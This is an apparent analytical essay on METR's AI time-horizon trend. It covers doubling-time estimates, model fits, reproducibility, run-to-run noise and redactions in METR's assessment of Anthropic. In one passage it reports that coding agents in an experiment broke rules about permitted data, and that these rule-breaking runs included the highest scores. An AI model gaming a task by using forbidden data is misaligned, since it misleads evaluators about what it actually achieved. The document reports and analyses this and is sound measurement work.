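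The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well but give different estimates for very reliable performance. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the logistic. The gap varies between models, and for Opus 4.6 the 99% horizons from the two curves METR fitted differ only by a factor of two or three. Still, Ord is right to call these horizons deeply uncertain, and anyone who needs 99% reliability should test for it directly instead of extrapolating from a 50% horizon.

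Ord's conclusion about what happens during a task is harder to support, because *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve can appear even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks, so 20% of the attempts that got through the first hour appear to fail in the second. In the ninth hour, the apparent loss is under 5%. The average failure rate falls because almost all of the successes at that length are on easy tasks, even though the agent hasn't become more reliable on either kind of task.

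Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. Rising hazards can produce the same curve. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth, so its curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises. More tasks would make the curve more precise but would not settle which of these is true.

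Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as a single run of a two-hour task of the same kind is to succeed. If the hazard rises during the task, two successes are more likely than that. Using this comparison, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data, and the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten best models in TH1.1. The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, however, because it was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten models when Zhao used only the tasks that baseliners had timed.

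Even repeated runs can show what happens within a task only if we assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with long chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on problems twice as long, the drop was about 32 percentage points.

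The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which made even the early steps harder. Arithmetic chains are very different from METR's software tasks, and it isn't known whether long software tasks are also harder from the start. METR scores only the end result of each run, so its data can't normally be used to tell whether they are. Zhao suggests that evaluators build long and short tasks with comparable beginnings and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

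## How a doubling time is computed and why it keeps changing

METR gets a growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons of record-setting models, plotted against their release dates. With logarithms to base 2, the line is

log₂(h) = a + b × t

where h is the horizon, t is the release date, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. When log₂(h) rises by one, the horizon has doubled, and at slope b that takes 1/b units of time. So

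doubling time = 1 / b

A slope of two doublings a year, for example, gives a doubling time of six months. METR fits the line by ordinary least squares, which gives every model the same weight. Claude Opus 4.5, whose TH1 interval runs from less than two hours to about 21 hours, therefore affects the line as much as a model whose horizon METR has estimated far more precisely.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

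If METR overstates every horizon by the same factor c, the logarithms become log₂(h) + log₂(c). The fitted line moves up by log₂(c), but its slope stays the same, and so does the doubling time. The error still affects forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon. A tenfold overstatement is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it makes each date about two years too early.

An error that grows from older to newer models changes the slope of the trend line, and so the estimated doubling time. Suppose the true doubling time is six months and the oldest and newest models came out 24 months apart. The time horizon then doubled four times, a 16-fold increase. If METR overrates the newest model's horizon by a factor of 1.5 relative to the oldest's, it measures a 24-fold increase, which is 4.58 doublings. Dividing 24 months by 4.58 gives a doubling time of about 5.2 months.

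In general, for two models released T months apart, with a true doubling time D and the newer one overrated by a factor r relative to the older,

measured doubling time = T / (T/D + log₂ r)

The same error matters much more over a short period. With r = 1.5 and D = 6 months, the measured doubling time is 5.7 months over six years but 3.8 months over half a year. Fitting a line to more models reduces the effect of an error in only one of them. With five models spaced six months apart and only the last overrated, the fitted line gives 5.4 months, compared with 5.2 from the first and last models alone.

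METR's regularization mistake was an error of this kind. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the error at up to 20% for recent models and less for earlier ones. METR published its TH1.1 growth rates in January, before it found the mistake. By the formula, the correction would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to about 137 at most.

### The published figures

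The table gives METR's doubling times and how much the horizon would grow in two years at each rate. The first five are from METR's January 2026 release of TH1.1.

| Tasks and models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, models since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 13 times |
| TH1, models since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 21 times |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 48 times |
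| TH1, models since 2024 | 109 days | 104 times |
| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 294 times |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 102 times |

METR gave no intervals for the two fits that start in 2024.

METR published the first five of these figures on the same day, for largely the same models. They differ because they use different start dates and tasks. Without knowing this, a reader could easily mistake the figures for a record of AI speeding up from one announcement to the next.

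Changing the doubling time from 165 to 131 days raises growth from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year, which is 26% faster. METR described progress as 20% more rapid, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time shortened, not how much growth sped up. Over two years, a doubling time of 131 days gives 48-fold growth, compared with 21-fold at 165 days.

Sampling error also compounds. Over two years, the interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time corresponds to growth of between 23-fold and 113-fold. METR's bootstrap redraws task families, tasks and runs but not models, so the interval doesn't account for how the doubling time might have differed if companies had released other models or METR had tested others.

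The 131-day figure is only just inside TH1's interval, and the 165-day figure is outside TH1.1's. This is a large shift for two suites that share most of their tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months after METR had added much harder tasks. This is longer than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) from TH1.1, but the tasks and models had both changed, so the difference doesn't mean that growth slowed in 2026. An error in the newest horizons could still change the estimate substantially. METR's correction for noise in the human times would lower frontier horizons on TH1.1 by about 30%, or roughly half a doubling. If the new tasks have a similar problem, and it affects only the newest models, the formula gives a doubling time of about 4.2 months instead of 3.6 over a one-year period, and 3.9 months over two years.

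### Start dates, records and missing models

When growth changes speed, a single trend line averages the rates before and after the change. Suppose horizons double every eight months for four years and then every four months for two. A line fitted to models released at even intervals over all six years gives a doubling time of about 6.4 months, although horizons never doubled at that rate. Starting the line at the change gives the correct recent doubling time, but only if the analyst knows when the change happened. An analyst who tries several start dates and picks the one with the fastest growth is partly selecting for random variation in the data.

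The earliest models also have a strong effect on the long-run line because they are far from the others. METR didn't retest any model from before 2023 for TH1.1, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 needed major changes to the scaffold. It combined the old estimates for pre-2023 models with the new estimates for later ones, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The unchanged figure is weak evidence that the new tasks made no difference, because the estimates for the early models still came from the old tasks.

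ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave separate figures in August 2025: around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's TH1 fit for all models since 2024 gave 109 days, faster than either of the two years. Models released after August may explain part of the gap, but the calculations probably also start from different models.

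With so few points, one release can greatly change a short trend. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes under TH1, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November, had 173 minutes. That is less than one doubling in seven months, or a doubling time of about eight months. Five days after Codex-Max, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes. Measured from o3 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is about four and a half months, so the apparent slowdown disappeared within a week. The trend since 2023 is steadier, but under TH1.1 it still rests on no more than 11 record-setting models.

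Counting only record-setting models makes sense for tracking the best AI available, and it keeps small or cheap models from lowering the trend line. But companies now release models more often, and several records in quick succession give that period more weight in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this matters by preparing the data in four ways. One used only records, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two converted the records into a daily series so that a burst of releases wouldn't count as extra evidence. Epoch's broad conclusions were the same each time.

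Gaps in METR's coverage are harder to correct. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon, and it warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Omitting a model that lies on the trend would hardly change the slope, but omissions matter more if METR tends to skip disappointing models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR adds models it expects to push the frontier, and argues that the logistic curve then produces a steady exponential almost automatically.

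The argument is partly right. On a logistic curve, equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by the same factor, so steady gains produce an exponential. But the curve doesn't require the gains to be steady or determine how many months apart they are. If the best models had stopped improving for a year, the plotted horizons would have flattened.

Release dates add further error, because companies have stronger models before the public does. A constant delay cancels out, as a constant error in the horizons does. But if a company holds back its older model for one month and its newer one for five, models finished 20 months apart appear 24 months apart on the chart. If the horizon doubled four times between them, the estimated doubling time is six months instead of the true five.

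Including unreleased models affected METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, which used an index called AECI instead of time horizons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. With the unreleased models included, the estimated pace since October 2025 was about 1.9 times the earlier one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same chart with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. Both the 1.9 and 1.63 figures imply a lasting acceleration, but a forecaster who counts the jump as part of the trend will expect more growth than one who doesn't.

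### Did growth really speed up?

The best case for a real acceleration comes from Epoch AI, which looked at METR's time horizons, its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an index of maths benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test. It fitted eight growth shapes to each, ranging from a straight line to a curve that goes to infinity at a specific date. To test how well each shape forecasts, Epoch fitted it to the early data, predicted the results of models released over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

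On every measure except WeirdML, the most accurate forecasts came from two trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their performance jumped once, then grew two to three times as fast as that of other models. Companies began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning in training at about the same time, so Epoch can't separate the effects of these two changes.

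Growth didn't speed up on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because companies haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, but warns that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures on which growth did speed up consist mainly of programming and maths, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

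*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) concluded that the four-month doubling time of recent models on METR's tasks was probably not an outlier, though Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

METR's change of task suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, which is one reason to think the apparent acceleration is an artefact. A slightly different selection of tasks could have made growth look slower, and nobody can say which selection better represents software work without first defining which work the suite should represent.

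The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the speed-up on TH1.1, and may have made it look smaller. Models needed little extra ability to cross that stretch, so growth in minutes should have looked unusually fast while they did, but it was faster afterwards. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon went from 3.5 to 60 minutes, doubling every 174 days. It then rose to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days.

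The second of these rates is uncertain because Opus 4.5's interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At the lower figure, the doubling time would be about 182 days and the acceleration would disappear. But the errors in the two models' horizons are partly shared, and Epoch found a speed-up on tests unrelated to METR's tasks. Mistakes in the human times are also unlikely to explain the acceleration, since ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed doubling times by less than 10%. The acceleration around 2024 is probably real for programming and maths, but its size is much less certain because the choice of tasks alone can change the measured rate by a quarter.

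Whether growth sped up again in late 2026 is still unsettled. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, broke from its earlier trend, but the capability indexes ECI and MCI did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests that let it write at length.

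### Exponential, faster or slower

A single doubling time assumes exponential growth. If growth is speeding up or slowing down relative to an exponential, the doubling time changes from month to month. METR's original paper compared an exponential with a straight line in minutes and with a hyperbola, and the exponential fitted far better. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

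In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested this more thoroughly on the TH1.1 data, using an item response model that lets ability follow one of four paths over time. On a linear path, ability rises steadily and horizons grow exponentially. On a quadratic path, growth keeps accelerating. A power law can be faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating path levels off.

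All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives the average predicted date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work, with the 95% range for each. Moss took the 125-year figure from a forecast of when AI could fully automate coding.

| Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
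| Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

If growth is exponential, Moss's doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That range covers only the uncertainty in the slope of the exponential curve. It leaves out the uncertainty about which curve to fit, and the exponential and quadratic curves reach 125 years on dates two and a half years apart.

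The power law gave no support to growth slower than exponential, yet the saturating path fitted as well as the others. These results are compatible because the data show no sign of a slowdown so far but can't rule out a ceiling above today's models. Moss also tried a path that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data hardly moved the estimated date from the one assumed at the start, so the METR results contain almost no information about whether or when such a point would come.

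Thomas Kwa replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the shapes probably wouldn't fit the early models. He guessed that an exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit best. Moss then added the older results and again found little difference between the fits, although the data had a visible bend that no smooth curve matched well. Epoch's two-line model can fit a bend directly, which may be why Epoch could reject a single straight line when Moss couldn't. Epoch also tested each curve more strictly, by using it to predict later models. But several other accelerating curves did well in these tests, so Epoch didn't settle on a precise growth rate either.

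*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. To call growth in capability exponential, one needs a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same change in temperature. Human time isn't such a scale for AI ability; the steps between 2 and 30 minutes, for example, are clearly uneven. It can still be correct to say that measured horizons grew exponentially, but a bend in the chart could come from the scale.

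Time horizons may also grow faster than ability once tasks become long. Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a month-long project can often be split into smaller pieces. In the extreme case, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, so their time horizon would rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. She doubts that splitting will work that well, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

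Changing the reference point can also shorten the measured doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human baseliners. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

A gap this large can arise because human success also falls with task length, but less steeply than AI success. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by β per doubling of task length for the AI and by δ for humans. A gain in AI ability that moves METR's horizon by one doubling then moves the point where the two curves cross by β / (β − δ) doublings. If δ is 0.72 times β, that is about 3.6 doublings, which matches the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9. The closer the curves are to parallel, the faster the crossing point moves, without limit. Both doubling times are therefore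 compatible with the same improvement in the models.

### How forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best measured model at the time was Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1. Extrapolating from that measurement to the end of December gives about 20 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, about 40 hours with 131 days, and about 110 hours with 89 days. The choice among these published growth rates therefore changes the result by more than the width of her 15-to-40-hour range. METR released the two faster doubling times, both from TH1.1, about two weeks after her forecast.

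In February, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours. Cotra's forecast could then be right only if the horizon doubled just once more in the remaining ten months, which she no longer thought very plausible. Because the estimate was noisy, she also looked at the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, four of them reliably. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

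That guess couldn't be checked with TH1.1, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Naam cites a conversion of ECI scores into METR-style horizons that gives 26.7 hours on 1 September at an 80% success rate. The 50% horizon would be longer, so this conversion puts AI beyond Cotra's original forecast four months early. But Naam argues that the horizons from such conversions far exceed what AI does in real work.

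Some expectations were too high. At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, and such progress might have meant eight-hour horizons by August. The best model that month, GPT-5, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that growth was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. METR's estimates passed eight hours about six months later. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that.

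## Whether outsiders can reproduce the estimates

An outsider could check METR's growth figures by recomputing them from the published data, by rerunning the same models on the same tasks, or by repeating the study with new tasks. Recomputing can expose mistakes in the analysis. Rerunning the models also tests whether the scores depended on luck or on METR's software. Only new tasks can test whether the trend depends on the ones METR chose. Outsiders have often recomputed the figures, but they can do very little rerunning or testing with new tasks.

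### Recomputing from METR's data

Kwa and colleagues released the code behind their figures, and METR's public repository now has the data for both TH1 and TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian, ErnestScribbler, Moss and Zhao all worked from METR's data, and *How to game the METR plot* used it to count the tasks that mattered most in 2025. Some of these analyses used statistical models quite different from METR's, but the growth rates barely changed, so the trend is very unlikely to result from METR's arithmetic.

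Running METR's own program is a weak check because it repeats any mistake in the code. Anyone who ran it before March 2026 would have got the same horizons that METR then cut by up to 20%. The figures in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* provide no check at all, because they come directly from METR's analysis.

The published data are least detailed about the human attempts at the tasks, which is why ErnestScribbler had to ask METR how it assigned people to tasks. Without the raw times for each attempt, an outsider has to accept METR's average for a task and can't, for example, recalculate it without one unusually slow person.

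### Rerunning the same tests

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. Only 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are public, and an outsider who tested a model on those alone would not get a time horizon comparable with METR's. Publishing the rest would let outsiders reproduce the estimates for a short time, but the suite would stop being a good test once the tasks entered training data. A second evaluator could run the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, which would at least separate the effect of METR's tasks from the effect of how METR runs them.

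Models can also become unavailable. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR tested o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks just before they were withdrawn, and had to use its old software. Open-weight models are less likely to become unavailable because anyone can keep a copy. METR has tested several, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but most record-setting models are closed.

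The nearest thing to an independent rerun is METR's own comparison of two programs for running the tests. METR built the first, Vivaria, in 2023 and has since moved to the second, Inspect. Five models attempted the TH1 tasks with both programs. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
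| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

METR compared each model's scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect. The difference for Sonnet 4.5 was not significant, although its horizon rose by a third. According to METR, GPT-4o and o3 did better because they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts, and Vivaria's happened to suit them. The differences don't seem to come from a few broken tasks. Scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three, which could easily be chance.

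Nobody intended the change of program to affect a model's measured ability, and METR could detect the effect only because it tested the same models twice. The change also affects the estimated growth rate. Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, which came out 18 months apart, the horizon doubled every 113 days according to the Vivaria results and every 102 days according to the Inspect results.

METR can't correct for this with a fixed factor, because the effect almost vanished on the new tasks. GPT-4o's horizon on those tasks was 6 minutes with Vivaria and 5 with Inspect, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. If Vivaria did inflate the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the TH1.1 trend starts slightly too high and growth since then has been a little faster than METR reports.

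### Why identical runs give different scores

Even with the same tasks, model and software, a second test will not give quite the same score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks at random among the likely ones. A different choice early in a run can lead the model to approach the whole task differently.

A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature zero the model should always pick the likeliest token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested whether that makes results repeatable. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in all. Depending on the setup, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Temperature zero did not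 make the scores more repeatable. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work and which other requests they process at the same time, and these differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

These results allow a rough estimate of the noise in METR's figures. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of around 1.5 points for one pass through 500 tasks. For 170 tasks it would be about 2.6 points, and averaging six runs per task would reduce it to about one point. Under TH1, Opus 4.5 scored five points more than GPT-5 overall and had twice the horizon, so one point corresponds to about a fifth of a doubling, or 15% of the horizon. Two tests of the same model would then typically differ by about 20%, so the 34% change for Sonnet 4.5 is not surprising.

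The true noise is probably lower, because models are more consistent on METR's tasks. One model in the SWE-bench experiment, DeepSWE-preview, solved 52.9% of the repairs at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. Its five attempts therefore had the same result on about 63% of the repairs. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had matching results.

Luck matters far more when a result depends on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They tested six combinations of agent software and model and ran each 52 times. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead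 28% to 44% of the time. METR averages over many tasks, which evens out most of this luck.

In the same experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, including the seven runs with the highest scores. A second tester who reviews runs less strictly could therefore get very different results from the same models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but they could not control how the hosting companies ran the models. A company that hosts a model can change the build, the load on its machines or the routing of requests at any time without telling testers.

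Some newer models give more consistent scores when a test is repeated. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make ten successive changes to a web application, repeated its whole test three times for the closed models. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Three repeats are too few to measure the spread well, but the sixfold difference suggests that different models need different margins of error.

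### When the machine affects the score

Coding agents install software, run programs and wait for them to finish, so their scores also depend on the computer they use. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. As Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains, the benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any run that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let runs exceed it temporarily.

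Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with six resource limits. From the strictest setup to one with no limit, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, and the share of runs that crashed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but didn't clearly improve the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory had begun to make the tasks easier. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which crashes the run unless there is plenty of memory, while others write the mathematics from scratch and are barely affected by the limit.

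The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but it has not measured this effect. It recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new time, memory and processor limits, set using Anthropic's method, and has fewer time-outs and errors than version 3.0.

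Faulty tasks can shift scores even more. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.958). Some defects in such benchmarks appear only after release, because outside software the task relies on has changed, so someone who reruns an old task may not be running the same test.

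Hardware limits can distort the slope in the same way as a fixed token budget. Runs on long tasks have more chances to run out of memory or hit a time limit, so underpowered machines would probably lower the newest models' scores most and make growth look too slow.

### Repeating the study with new tasks

METR has extended its own study twice, in TH1.1 and in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and found fast growth both times. These results support the trend, but they aren't independent evidence, because the same organisation chose the tasks and decided how long they take people. A bias in how it made those choices could affect all three studies.

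An outside team would need a lot of money to time people on the tasks, and it would need to know what kind of tasks to collect. METR has described its principles for choosing tasks in several places, but it says that updating the suite highlighted the need to define which tasks it wants to measure. If another team followed the published principles and found a doubling time of six months, nobody could tell whether METR was wrong or the team had collected a different mix of software work.

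The withdrawn models also limit new studies. An early METR fit used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. When METR extended that fit by a year, the 95% interval for the horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years. METR made its set of very short tasks partly to include models from before GPT-4 and cover a longer period. Those tasks are unpublished, and many of the old models are gone or hard to run. An independent team starting now could check the recent doubling time reasonably well, but would struggle to check the trend since 2019.

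### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is much harder to reproduce than METR's time horizon estimates. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their range of 1.3 to 3 times is a judgement about what would not surprise them, not a confidence interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

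METR itself could do only the simplest kind of check. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for the assessment. It had separately tested one of them, and discloses in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the early version it tested appears in the assessment as "Model 3 Early".

Most of the evidence that outsiders can examine is about AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

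With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so reports higher scores than Epoch would find. Independent scores for the released models could help settle this, but outsiders cannot score the unreleased ones. On the public evidence alone, some acceleration is likely, and a factor of two is plausible but far from established.

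METR had stronger reasons for its conclusion than those it could publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's list of what it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz especially regrets losing the bottleneck analysis, since one of METR's main conclusions is that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

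METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two competent readers might therefore have reached different conclusions from it, which makes a second reader more valuable. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also disclosed that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

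A redaction in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 kept public readers from seeing how close the company's estimate of AI's effect on its research speed was to a factor of 2. The public version said that AI was speeding up the research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered it more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

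Anthropic says the redacted material is commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. It repeated this to a committee of the British House of Commons that had asked for the full report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK office, says in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December, that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but can't hand over the omitted material. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic's agreement does little to confirm the conclusions, because Anthropic is the company being assessed.

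Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and wants the US Congress to see the full version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the redactions among the assessment's important limitations but still considers its central finding significant.

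Byrne has the better argument on confidential access. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish details of how Anthropic trains its models, but White does not explain in the letter why a committee couldn't read them in private. Members of Parliament would need technical advisers to understand much of the material, and the public would then rely on two readers instead of one.

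## Whether other measures show the same growth

Recomputing METR's figures or rerunning its tests can only confirm how fast models improve on METR's own kind of task, but people usually cite the trend as evidence about AI capabilities in general. That use depends on the tests' construct validity, i.e. whether they measure what their users take them to measure. If the trend holds for AI capabilities in general and not only for self-contained software work, other measures should show similar growth, though not necessarily similar levels.

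### Why METR's tasks may suit AI systems

Kwa and colleagues named five ways their tasks differ from real ones, all of which Witkin quotes. A program can score every task. No task involves other agents to work with or compete against. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment changes little unless the model changes it. An engineer repairing a payment system while customers are using it faces most of the difficulties these tasks leave out.

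Automatic scoring matters most because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick way to recognise success, so any task that a program can grade can become a training exercise. METR's limitations post argues that, to make gradable tasks on which models do no better than in real work, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do. If it can't, its horizons are too long for work in general. The slope is also too steep if companies have done more of this training over time, since newer models then gain more from it.

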